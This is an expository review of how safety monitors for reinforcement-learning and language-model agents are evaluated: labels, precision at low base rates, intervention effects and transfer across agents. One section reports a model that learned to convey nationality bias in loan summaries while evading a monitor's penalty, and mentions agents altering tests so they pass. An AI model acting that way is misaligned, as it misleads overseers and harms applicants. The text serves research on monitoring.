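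PEDM, the next-state predictor that did best in the matched-time comparison by Mittag and colleagues, mostly missed these disturbances. If a speed sensor reads 2 metres per second too high at two successive steps, the change between the readings is still correct, so a one-step predictor may detect nothing unusual.

DEXTER, the researchers' new detector, examines the last ten steps together. It calculates statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings, and passes them to an *isolation forest*. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to points that take few splits to separate from the rest. The table averages the published AUROCs over the conditions in each group. In the conventional tests, the faults included noisy or offset actions, changed body masses and outside forces.

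| Fault | Conditions | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise as the only input | 2 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in what the agent observes | 18 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Conventional faults, minor | 10 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Conventional faults, severe | 10 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The tests with noisy observations used Cart-Pole, Acrobot (a swinging two-part arm) and Reacher (a robot arm that moves to a target). The tests with noisy states and those with conventional faults used Cart-Pole and Reacher.

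PEDM would have looked like the better choice in a study that tested only severe conventional faults, and DEXTER in one that tested only correlated noise. Their warning times differ just as much. For a severe outside force in Cart-Pole, PEDM raised an alarm after an average of 1.1 steps, while DEXTER averaged 200, the value assigned when a detector never finds the fault. For correlated noise alone, PEDM's figure was 200 steps and DEXTER's was 20 to 28. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

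DEXTER had an advantage on the new faults because the researchers changed correlation over time, which is one of the statistics it calculates. The link between these faults and danger is also uncertain. The researchers chose three noise levels that lowered the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%, but they measured those losses with uncorrelated noise. Their main results don't show how much more harm the correlation does, so an alarm may count as correct under the label even if the agent performs as well as before.

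A better test would take several types of fault from maintenance records or from incidents with the actual machine. It would also let each run continue after the fault and record whether a violation follows. Each run would then have separate labels for the fault and the violation, so an evaluator could count how many alarms were for faults that led to no violation.

### When the violation is an intention

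A simulator can detect a collision by checking whether two vehicles overlap. For language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, some feared violations have no such check. One is strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers currently lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector for it.

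In one of their cases, a different research group used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise loan applications. Another copy of the model read the summary and decided on the loan. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities more critically, which conveyed the bias without triggering the monitor's penalty.

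This behaviour misleads the monitor, but it could arise in different ways. The model might plan to hide the reason for its decision, or training might have given it a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, without any representation of the monitor. The text of the summary fits both explanations. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that only further investigation could show which explanation is correct.

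An evaluator can tell deception from a learned habit by changing the circumstances. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden may have deceived its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, an evaluator could tell the loan model that nobody will check its summaries and see whether it starts to mention nationality.

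With language models, however, changing the prompt may alter more than the evaluator intended. Many tests put a model in an invented scene, such as one where a guard hides a security breach from the President, and label false statements as dishonest. One model answered the guard prompt with stage directions about its own posture and voice, as if writing fiction. In another experiment, researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that the researchers think its belief changed, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake rather than a lie.

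Smith and colleagues examine several workarounds. Evaluators can look for statements that the model believes are false, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can train a model to hold a chosen belief, but then they have to check that the training worked. They can also label a run as deceptive when the model writes out a plan to deceive in its reasoning. These labels are usually clear, but any run where the model deceives without writing out a plan counts as honest, and a detector that only searches for incriminating words could get a perfect score. Methods developed on simple examples may work on strategic deception, but nobody can verify this without good examples of strategic deception.

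The researchers discuss the more practical option of specifying a concrete behaviour, such as altering a software test so that it passes. Different evaluators can agree on whether this happened, although it doesn't settle whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

### The case for simple labels

The same argument supports the labels in SMARLA. Laboratories that apply a rule such as "more than 2.4 units from the centre" will all label the same episode the same way, and applying it takes almost no time. Zolfagharian and colleagues needed labels for 11,400 training and testing episodes, which would have taken a person 190 hours at one minute each. Human labels might not have been more accurate, either. Guérin and colleagues discuss a set of images that two people had independently judged unusual, and point out that the images people find difficult are not necessarily the ones a network gets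 wrong.

A simple label is also more informative when a monitor fails than when it succeeds. If a monitor can't predict collisions, even with clear examples and a strong signal in the reward, it is unlikely to predict subtler dangers. Predicting collisions is necessary, but a monitor that does so might still miss a hazard that nobody labelled.

Researchers can keep simple labels and check how much the results depend on them, often without running the agent again, because the recorded states contain the positions needed to apply other rules. In Cart-Pole, they could move the boundary from 2.4 to 2.2 units, or count a dropped pole as unsafe, then retrain the monitor and compare the results. For each of the 46 false positives on the highway, the recordings would show how close the car came to another vehicle after the alarm. If the road ahead was clear, the alarms were false, but if many of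 those episodes were near misses, the monitor detects danger better than its score suggests.

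## Do the usual scores show whether a monitor would help?

Even with sound labels, a monitor can score well and still be of little use. For highway driving, Zolfagharian and colleagues report a weighted precision of 96.3% at step 10 for SMARLA, the classifier that predicts violations from Q-values, yet fewer than half of its alarms came before a collision. Both can be true because weighted precision mostly measures how well the monitor recognises safe drives.

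### Weighted and macro scores

In 1,000 test episodes, the monitor predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms. If both counts come from the same alarm rule, we can calculate other scores from them, such as precision.

| | Collision | No collision | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 46 | 86 |
| No alarm | 19 | 895 | 914 |

The precision of the alarms is 40/86, or 47%. If the 40 hits came instead from the rule that uses the forest's plain estimate, which raised 40 false alarms, the precision is 40/80, or 50%.

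*Weighted precision* also includes a precision for the safe class, which is the share of episodes without an alarm that really were safe (895/914). It then averages the two in proportion to the number of episodes in each class:

$$0.059\times 0.465+0.941\times 0.979\approx 0.949$$

Collisions have only 6% of the weight in weighted precision, so the score would still be 92% if every alarm had been false and the safe class had kept its precision. *Weighted recall* is even less informative, because it equals the share of all episodes that the monitor classifies correctly. Here that is 93.5%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm gets 94.1%.

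The counts in the table give an F1 of 0.55 for collisions and 0.96 for safe drives, so macro F1 is 76%, compared with 48% for a monitor that never raises an alarm. The published macro F1 at step 15 is higher, at 85%, probably because it ignores false alarms that the monitor had withdrawn by then. If an alarm triggers the brakes, the count over whole episodes is the relevant one.

### Precision when violations are rare

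The simulated car collided in 5.9% of its 30-step drives. If a step lasts one second, the simulator's default, that is a collision about every eight minutes. Any car that people would agree to ride in has a far lower base rate, and precision falls with it. For a base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies this formula to SMARLA's three test results, with recall and the false-positive rate held fixed.

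| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Precision at the tested base rate | 90% | 99% | 47% |
| Precision if 1% of episodes are unsafe | 45% | 81% | 12% |
| Precision if 0.1% are unsafe | 8% | 30% | 1.4% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the highway monitor would raise about 72 false alarms for every correct one, interrupting the car unnecessarily about six times an hour. Even that base rate means a collision about every eight hours, which is still very unsafe driving.

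To reach a precision of 50% at this base rate, the highway monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.07%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,500 safe drives. An evaluator would need about 4,400 safe drives without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, but the test contained only 941 safe drives.

These projections assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as the agent gets safer, but either could change. A better driver may avoid the obvious collisions and have only those that are hard to predict, so recall would fall. If collisions are rarer because there is less traffic, false alarms may also become rarer.

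### An alarm on every run

When failures are common, F1 can make a weak monitor look good. Cho and colleagues built a live monitor on Automata, their predictor for language-model agents. The monitor raises an alarm mainly when the agent keeps cycling through the same states. On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, it had 85.9% precision, 95.5% recall and an F1 score of 0.904, and raised its alarms 32% of the way through a run on average.

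However, 84.3% of those runs failed. Raising an alarm on every run would give a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.91, slightly higher than the monitor's. Cho and colleagues make this comparison and note that F1 depends mostly on the failure rate.

The paper also reports a *lift* of 1.02 for the monitor but does not define the term for this table. The figures fit precision divided by base rate, since 0.859/0.843 = 1.02. Elsewhere, the paper gives one step a lift of 3.66 "over base rate" when 90% of the runs containing that step failed and the overall failure rate was 24.6%, which is the same ratio. A lift of 1 means that a run with an alarm is no more likely to fail than any other run. If this reading is right, dividing precision by lift gives the failure rates for the other collections, and those rates give the F1 score of a monitor that raises an alarm on every run.

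| Runs | Failure rate | Monitor's lift | Monitor's F1 | F1 of an alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 84% | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 60% | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 33% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| SWE-smith | 16% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Only the airline monitor beats the constant alarm. In 1,000 SWE-agent runs, the monitor would flag 805 of the 843 failures but also 132 of the 157 successes, a false-positive rate of 84%. On SWE-smith, its recall of 100% and lift of 1.00 imply that it flagged practically every run. The paper reports that it avoided 83% of the remaining computation there, but it would have done so by stopping almost every run, including the 84% that were going to succeed.

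Choosing a threshold by F1 also gives the wrong one if the alarm stops a run automatically. With a much stricter threshold for cycling, the SWE-agent monitor caught only 11.3% of failures but raised no false alarms. Its F1 score fell to 0.20, although Cho and colleagues reasonably recommend this setting for automatic stops. Papers would make such cases visible by reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately, next to the scores of an alarm that always sounds and one that never does.

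### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and the false-positive rate still count alarms, not what the alarms achieve. Guerin and colleagues propose measuring the consequences instead. Their framework needs two *returns*. The safety return $R^S$ adds up how safe the situation is from a given moment to the end of the episode, and the mission return $R^M$ adds up progress on the task. For a perception model $f$, a monitor $m$, a model $f^*$ that never errs and $n$ test inputs $x_i$, the three measures are:

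$$\text{safety gain}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f,m}(x_i)-R^S_f(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f^*}(x_i)-R^S_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^M_f(x_i)-R^M_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$$

Safety gain is the harm the monitor removes, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the progress lost by using the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, so their sum is the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

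The simplest returns are 0 for a missed error or a false alarm and 1 otherwise. For whole episodes of SMARLA's highway test, they give a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.019 and an availability cost of 0.046. This assumes that every correct alarm prevents the collision and every false alarm loses one drive.

Guerin and colleagues show how much such assumptions matter in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives along a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in the danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the same monitor with two sets of returns.

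| What the returns measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three quarters of the errors and loses little driving time when each frame is scored separately. Over whole drives, it prevents about four of the eight accidents but loses 80% of the driving time, because the car stays stopped after an alarm. In a 220-frame drive, a single false alarm at frame 20 loses 0.5% of the drive if only that frame is counted as lost, but 91% if the car never moves again.

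The same effect can change which monitor looks better. Suppose two monitors catch the same accidents in ten drives of 100 frames. Monitor A raises one false alarm halfway through every drive. Monitor B raises 50 in a row, filling the second half of a single drive. Counted frame by frame, A has an availability cost of 10/1,000 = 0.01 and B has one of 0.05, so A looks better. If the first alarm ends the drive, A loses half of every drive and its availability cost rises to 0.50, while B's stays at 0.05.

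False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that have lost their position and must choose a landing area from a camera image. The monitor rejects any area it judges to contain roads or buildings, and if no area is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The safety gain was 0.805 when returns were based on the unsafe areas rejected, but 0.108 when they were based on the safety of the place finally chosen. For some images the latter gain was negative because the monitor had rejected the good landing areas.

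### Five monitors, two definitions of error

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the three measures to five monitors of a car's object detector. Each monitor uses conditions such as the weather, time of day and image brightness to predict whether the detector will fail. One set of returns counts every missed object as an error, while the other counts only missed objects that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

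The published values need adjusting because safety gain and residual hazard don't add up to the same total for every monitor, as they should. For missed objects, the total is 0.47 for two monitors and about 0.40 or 0.41 for the other three. The totals nearly agree if the three lower ones are averages over all 2,626 validation images and the other two are averages over the roughly 2,290 images within the study's permitted driving conditions. The table uses this assumption to reconstruct the share of errors each monitor caught and the share of images it flagged.

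| Monitor | Missed objects: caught | Missed objects: flagged | Hazardous misses: caught | Hazardous misses: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 46% | 23% | 45% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 39% | 38% | 39% |
| Neural network | 7% | 8% | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The random monitor has the highest safety gain for missed objects, and the neural network has the highest for hazardous misses. The change of definition can't be the only reason, because the neural network flagged 8% of the images in one comparison and 77% in the other. Its training or its threshold must have changed too.

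Lift also equals the share caught divided by the share flagged. For missed objects, it is close to 1 for all five monitors, so none did clearly better than flagging images at random. There were only about 13 hazardous misses, too few to distinguish the monitors. Salvi and colleagues favour their own fuzzy-rule monitor because of its low availability cost. But it caught none of the hazardous misses, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain and no availability cost.

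### When an alarm changes what happens next

In SMARLA's tests, alarms had no effect on the agent. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode run to its end so that they could label it and measure the alarm's lead time. They needed to do this to measure prediction, but the recordings can't show what would have happened if the car had braked in response to an alarm.

A fallback may start too late or not work. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop under hard braking (8 metres per second squared), but one second of warning gives it only 30. The CARLA experiment avoids this problem by letting the car stop instantly. In *TAIL-Safe*, the robot-arm study, one nearly perfect detector could rarely guide the robot back to safety.

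A fallback can also take the agent into situations that were not in the monitor's training data. SMARLA's zero-or-one rows keep a 1 for every abstract state visited so far, so the estimated risk may stay high after the car has braked and the danger has passed. The recorded tests don't show when the agent could safely take back control.

Intervening can also spoil a run that was going well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), which describes a critic, a model that judges an agent's work as it proceeds. The critic predicted failures well on recorded runs, but its interventions could lower the agent's success rate by disrupting runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

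A critic that helps one agent can hurt a stronger one. Suppose a critic flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, and that intervening rescues a quarter of the failing runs it interrupts but ruins three quarters of the successful ones. If the agent would solve 80 of 100 tasks on its own, the critic raises 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones. Intervening then gains 4.5 tasks and loses 6, a net loss of 1.5. If the agent would solve only 50, the critic raises 45 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and the net gain is 7.5 tasks.

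For a safety monitor, the two kinds of outcome differ in importance. Let $P$ be the precision, $r$ the chance that intervening prevents a violation that was coming, and $d$ the chance that it spoils a safe run. Let $H$ be the harm of a violation and $C$ the cost of a spoiled run. Acting on alarms is worthwhile on average if

$$\frac{H}{C}>\frac{1-P}{P}\times\frac{d}{r}$$

Suppose braking prevents half of the collisions that SMARLA predicts on the highway, and every false alarm spoils a drive. At the tested precision of 47%, the monitor is worth using only if a collision is at least 2.3 times as bad as a spoiled drive. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision falls to 1.4% and the required ratio rises to about 144. Most people would accept the false alarms in both cases if the collision could kill someone, so a precision of 1.4% doesn't by itself make a monitor worthless. But a human driver who gets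 72 false alarms for each correct one may stop responding, which would lower $r$.

Recorded runs are enough when an alarm only ends the run, because the outcome is then known. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could therefore calculate from recordings how many tokens early stopping would save. When an alarm leads to a warning, a retry or a change of course, only live runs show the result.

### Risk estimates that keep their meaning

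The decision to intervene also depends on whether situations with an estimated risk of 40% turn out to be unsafe about 40% of the time. AUROC can't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor halved all its risk estimates, its AUROC would stay the same, but no estimate would ever exceed an alarm threshold of 50%.

The meaning of a score can also change during a run. If 40% of the episodes scored at 40% on step 5 end in a violation, but only 10% of those scored at 40% on step 20 do, a fixed threshold of 40% corresponds to a much higher risk at step 5 than at step 20. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues credit this concern to Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), who argue in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that AUROC doesn't measure whether probabilities stay meaningful during a run, and who propose a *proper score* for whole runs.

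A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, a standard example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none), so lower is better. If the true risk is 30%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 30% (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The average risk estimate is enough for a rough check of calibration. About 6% of highway drives end in a collision, so a calibrated monitor's estimates at the first step should average about 6%. The count-based version of SMARLA with very wide buckets started above 50%, so it would have failed this check.

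### Running the same seeds with the monitor on

To measure benefit, an evaluator can run each episode twice from the same seed, once with the monitor disconnected and once with its alarms triggering the fallback. Guerin and colleagues used this design for the pedestrian scene. For SMARLA's highway agent, it could work as follows:

1. Fix the monitor, the threshold and the fallback, for example braking until the road ahead is clear and then returning control to the agent.
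2. Choose 1,000 new seeds and run each one with the monitor disconnected and again with it connected.
3. Run the seeds a third time with alarm times borrowed from other episodes. If the car does just as well, the benefit comes from braking more often and not from the monitor's judgement.
4. For each seed, record whether the monitor prevented a collision, caused one or made no difference, and how much driving time it cost.

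Pairing the runs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 59 drives end in a collision without the monitor and 39 with it, because it prevents 25 collisions and causes 5. If we ignore the pairing, the estimated reduction is 20 collisions, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 39. Using the pairs narrows the interval to about 9 to 31, because seeds with the same outcome in both runs no longer add noise.

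Each vehicle needs its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise, one extra braking decision could change every other driver's random choices, and the two runs would differ for reasons unrelated to the fallback. If the agent or simulator can't reproduce a run exactly, the evaluator can repeat each seed several times under both conditions and compare the averages.

When runs are reproducible, the test takes little extra computation. The two runs from a seed are identical until the first alarm, so only episodes with an alarm need a second run. In SMARLA's highway test, 86 of the 1,000 episodes had an alarm. If the researchers had saved the seeds, they could have rerun those 86 with working brakes to see how many of the 40 predicted collisions the car could avoid, and whether any of the 46 false alarms caused a new collision.

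## Does a monitor still work when the agent changes?

Testing a monitor on the agent that supplied its training data does not show whether it will work on a different agent, and engineers rarely keep an agent fixed. They may retrain it from a new random seed, train it for longer, switch to a different learning algorithm, or train it with the monitor already in place. Each change produces a new policy, and the monitor can fail on that policy for two reasons. First, the monitor's inputs may change meaning, for example when the same danger produces different Q-values. Second, different situations may become dangerous, because one agent can handle a situation that makes another crash.

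### How Q-values tie a monitor to its agent

If engineers multiply every reward in Cart-Pole by 10 and retrain the agent, the best policy stays the same, because every Q-value becomes ten times as large and the best action in each state still has the highest one. But SMARLA now assigns those Q-values to different buckets. At the Cart-Pole bucket width of 0.11, a Q-value of 1.05 falls into bucket 10 (1.05/0.11 ≈ 9.5, rounded up). After the change, that Q-value becomes 10.5 and falls into bucket 96. Each step originally earned one point, so a state about one step from the end now falls into a bucket that used to hold states about eleven steps from the end.

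Most of the new buckets will not appear in the monitor's training data. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, keeping the pole up indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so the buckets in the training data stop at about 910. The same states are now worth about 1,000 points and fall near bucket 9,091. SMARLA ignores abstract states that never occurred in training, so most entries in its row of zeros and ones would stay at zero whatever the cart did. If the whole row stayed at zero, every episode would get the same risk estimate and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

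The monitor would probably raise no alarms either. With the original agent, the earliest alarm before a violation came at step 22, which suggests that a nearly empty row scores below the threshold. A monitor that had caught all 99 violations might then catch none, and nothing would look broken. Engineers could detect the problem by counting the ignored states, which should be few in each episode.

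A change of scale is easy to reverse for anyone who knows about it. A bucket width of 1.1 restores every original bucket number, because

$$\left\lceil \frac{10\,Q}{1.1}\right\rceil=\left\lceil \frac{Q}{0.11}\right\rceil$$

But Zolfagharian and colleagues designed SMARLA for engineers who can't see the reward function, and they might not learn that the scale had changed.

A new random seed causes a smaller shift that is harder to correct. Two networks trained on the same rewards give slightly different estimates for the same state. A 1% difference on a Cart-Pole state worth 100 points puts the two values nine buckets apart. In Mountain-Car, where the buckets are 5 wide, a 1% difference on a Q-value of −60 crosses a bucket boundary only about 12% of the time. But an abstract state stays the same only if the Q-values for all three actions stay in their buckets, so about a third of the states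 would still change if the crossings were independent. Dividing each agent's Q-values by their average would remove a difference in scale, but not differences that vary from state to state.

Changing the agent's learning algorithm can systematically shift its Q-value estimates. DQN tends to overestimate Q-values, and Double DQN, the variant that Zolfagharian and colleagues used, reduces this tendency. Algorithms that learn a policy directly may produce no Q-values, in which case SMARLA can't monitor their agents.

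### Retraining the monitor or reusing it

The claim that SMARLA works regardless of the agent's level of training could mean that the method suits any agent if engineers record new episodes, choose a new bucket width and train a new forest. It could also mean that an existing forest keeps working when the agent changes. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that the best range for the bucket width depends on the agent as well as on the environment and the reward, which counts against this second, stronger reading. Their experiments can't confirm either reading because they cover only one level of training per environment.

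Retraining the monitor solves the problem of shifted buckets, but it requires failures from the new agent. An agent that failed in 1% of its runs would need about 21,500 runs to produce 215 unsafe episodes, the number that the Cart-Pole forest learned from. The safer the new agent is, the more runs it takes to train a monitor from scratch, which makes reusing the old one more attractive.

### A blocker that worked on several agents

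One trained monitor did transfer between agents in an experiment with Atari games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) watched an agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to a "catastrophe", which in Pong meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. They then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate their decisions from the screen image and the agent's proposed action. They set its threshold low enough to miss as few catastrophes as possible. When the blocker took over from them, it replaced dangerous actions with safe ones and penalized the agent for each one.

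Saunders and colleagues trained the blocker on an agent that learned with A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. They then used the blocker on A3C agents with different network designs and settings, on a Double DQN agent, and on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe for all of these agents. The agents still mastered Pong, so false alarms can't have been frequent enough to prevent learning.

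Two features of the experiment help to explain this result. The blocker's inputs mean the same thing for every agent, because a paddle at the bottom of the screen looks the same whichever network moves it. The catastrophes were also ones that an agent could avoid at the last moment, so the blocker never had to predict what the agent would do later. For a violation further ahead, the risk in a state $s$ depends on the policy $\pi$:

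$$p_\pi(s)=\Pr(\text{violation within } n \text{ steps}\mid s,\ \text{actions follow } \pi)$$

A car 40 metres behind a slow lorry may be safe if its policy brakes early, but in serious danger if its policy changes lane at the last second. When the monitor looks only one step ahead ($n = 1$) and knows the proposed action, the policy makes no difference to the risk. SMARLA's Cart-Pole alarms came more than 100 steps before the violation on average, so they were forecasts of one agent's behaviour. A longer lead time makes an alarm more useful but harder to transfer to another agent.

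Pong is also a very easy case. A program that read the paddle's position could replace the blocker for any agent, and Saunders and colleagues chose the catastrophe because it was simple to learn. But for the agents that navigate buildings, the same signal could indicate danger in one agent and safety in another, so an alarm rule reused across agents might be triggered in the safer episodes.

### More training

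An agent doesn't necessarily become steadily safer as it keeps training. After an A3C agent had mastered Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe that the blocker had to stop. While training continued, it made about 1.2 attempts per 100 episodes. The rate fell to 0.3 when they stopped the learning, and to zero when they also had the agent always take its most probable action. During continued training, the probability the policy assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

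The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*. Once an agent stops making a mistake, it no longer gets the examples that taught it to avoid the mistake, and later updates can undo what it learned. Two saved versions of an agent may therefore play equally well but carry different risks. A monitor's precision on one version may not hold for the next, even if its inputs still mean the same thing.

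Earlier versions of an agent are also useful for collecting failures, because they fail more often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) describes a simulated humanoid agent that fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting 215 failures from it, the number available to SMARLA's Cart-Pole forest, would take about 24 million episodes, whereas training the agent took fewer than 300,000.

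The researchers therefore trained their failure predictor on episodes from the agent's own training, when it was weaker. The predictor is a neural network that takes a starting condition and the stage of training, plus the amount of random exploration where the algorithm uses it. It outputs the probability of failure. They explain the idea with a simplified case in which this probability is a product,

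$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of starting condition $x$ and $h(\theta)$ is how prone version $\theta$ of the agent is to failure. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it provides examples for learning $g$ 1,000 times as fast.

The predictor may misestimate the failure probability $h$ for the finished agent, which almost never fails, but a search for failures only requires it to rank starting conditions correctly. Suppose an early version of the agent fails in 40% of episodes from one start and 20% from another, while the finished agent fails in 0.004% and 0.002%. The first start is still the better one to test. A live monitor with a fixed threshold would transfer less well, because a threshold of 30% would separate the two starts for the early version but never trigger an alarm for the finished agent.

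The table compares random testing with testing guided by the predictor. The first two rows show medians over five agents in each environment, and the last two show the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
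| To estimate the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

To estimate the failure rate, the method tests risky starts more often and gives each of their failures less weight. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being tested.

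The approach works only if weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues note. One of their comparisons partly tests this. Instead of using a predictor, they reran the starts from which the humanoid had failed during training, beginning with the most recent. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, compared with 33 with the predictor, and for one of the five agents, none of the old starts led to a failure any more. Apparently, the agents had learned to handle most of the particular starts that used to defeat them, but the general pattern of difficult starts remained.

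DreamTest and the classifier by Biagiola and Tonella, which also learned from an agent's training record, offer further support. But like the DeepMind predictor, they choose tests before a run, so none of these results shows that a monitor trained on weaker versions of the agent works on a stronger version during an episode.

SMARLA groups states into buckets by their Q-values, which complicates the plan to collect extra unsafe episodes from late in the agent's training. Unlike a humanoid's starting pose, which means the same thing for every version of the agent, the Q-values for a given state change as the network learns, so the same state may fall into a different bucket. Researchers could avoid this mismatch by feeding the recorded states into the finished network and using its Q-values, but the actions and outcomes would still come from the older policy.

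### Stronger agents may give weaker signals

Retraining a monitor helps only if the new agent's behaviour contains some warning of failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared repeated attempts by the same language model at the same task and found less warning in stronger models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.662 (p = 0.0038). The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. On SWE-agent, the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

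The AUROCs for individual models are imprecise because LiveClawBench provides only 1,000 same-task pairs for all 17 models, or about 59 each if the pairs are evenly spread. With three attempts per task, AUROCs produced by chance would then have a standard deviation of about 0.075. The two strongest models' AUROCs are both within one standard deviation of 0.5, so their failures may be somewhat predictable or not predictable at all, and the value below 0.5 isn't evidence of a reversed signal. The weakest model's AUROC is more than four standard deviations above chance.

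Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call the trend an association and don't claim that capability causes it, because the models differ in other ways. The tasks also differ between models, since a task counts only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it. A weak model's mixed results may come from easy tasks that a strong model always solves, leaving only harder tasks in the strong model's evaluation. Failed attempts at the easy tasks might show obvious errors and repetition. Comparing the two models only on tasks where both have mixed results would remove the difference in tasks, although few such tasks may exist.

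In the same study, a monitor that Sunny Dubey released in 2026 transferred poorly to the coding runs in SWE-rebench. Its pooled AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.55 through the first thirty steps and rose to between 0.58 and 0.60 later in the runs, where its within-task AUROC was 0.55 to 0.57. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

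A weaker signal in stronger language models doesn't show that the signal also weakens as reinforcement learning agents get better at balancing poles or driving. A similar decline is plausible, because training tends to remove the most common and obvious failures first. Researchers could test this with little effort by saving an agent at several stages of training, fitting a monitor to each version with the same number of failures, and comparing the within-start AUROCs.

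### Training with the monitor in place

When a monitor can block or penalise actions during training, it influences the policy it will later watch. Saunders and colleagues trained agents this way in Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes, but the agents weren't necessarily safe by themselves. The Pong agent attempted catastrophic actions 1.2 times per 100 episodes, and these were harmless only because the blocker stopped them, so the results describe the agent and blocker together.

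Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, can happen in more varied ways, and because the game sometimes lets an agent earn more points by dying. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average rate fell from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, about 98% below the rate of 0.005 without oversight.

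A blocker's recall can fall during training even if the blocker doesn't change. Suppose it stops 990 of the first 1,000 attempted catastrophes, a recall of 99%. Penalties teach the agent to make fewer attempts of the kinds the blocker catches, while training reinforces any missed kind that earns reward. If the next million frames contain 100 attempts of the kinds it catches and 400 of the kinds it misses, recall falls to 20%. A test on recordings from before this training would still give 99%, because they contain the old mixture of attempts.

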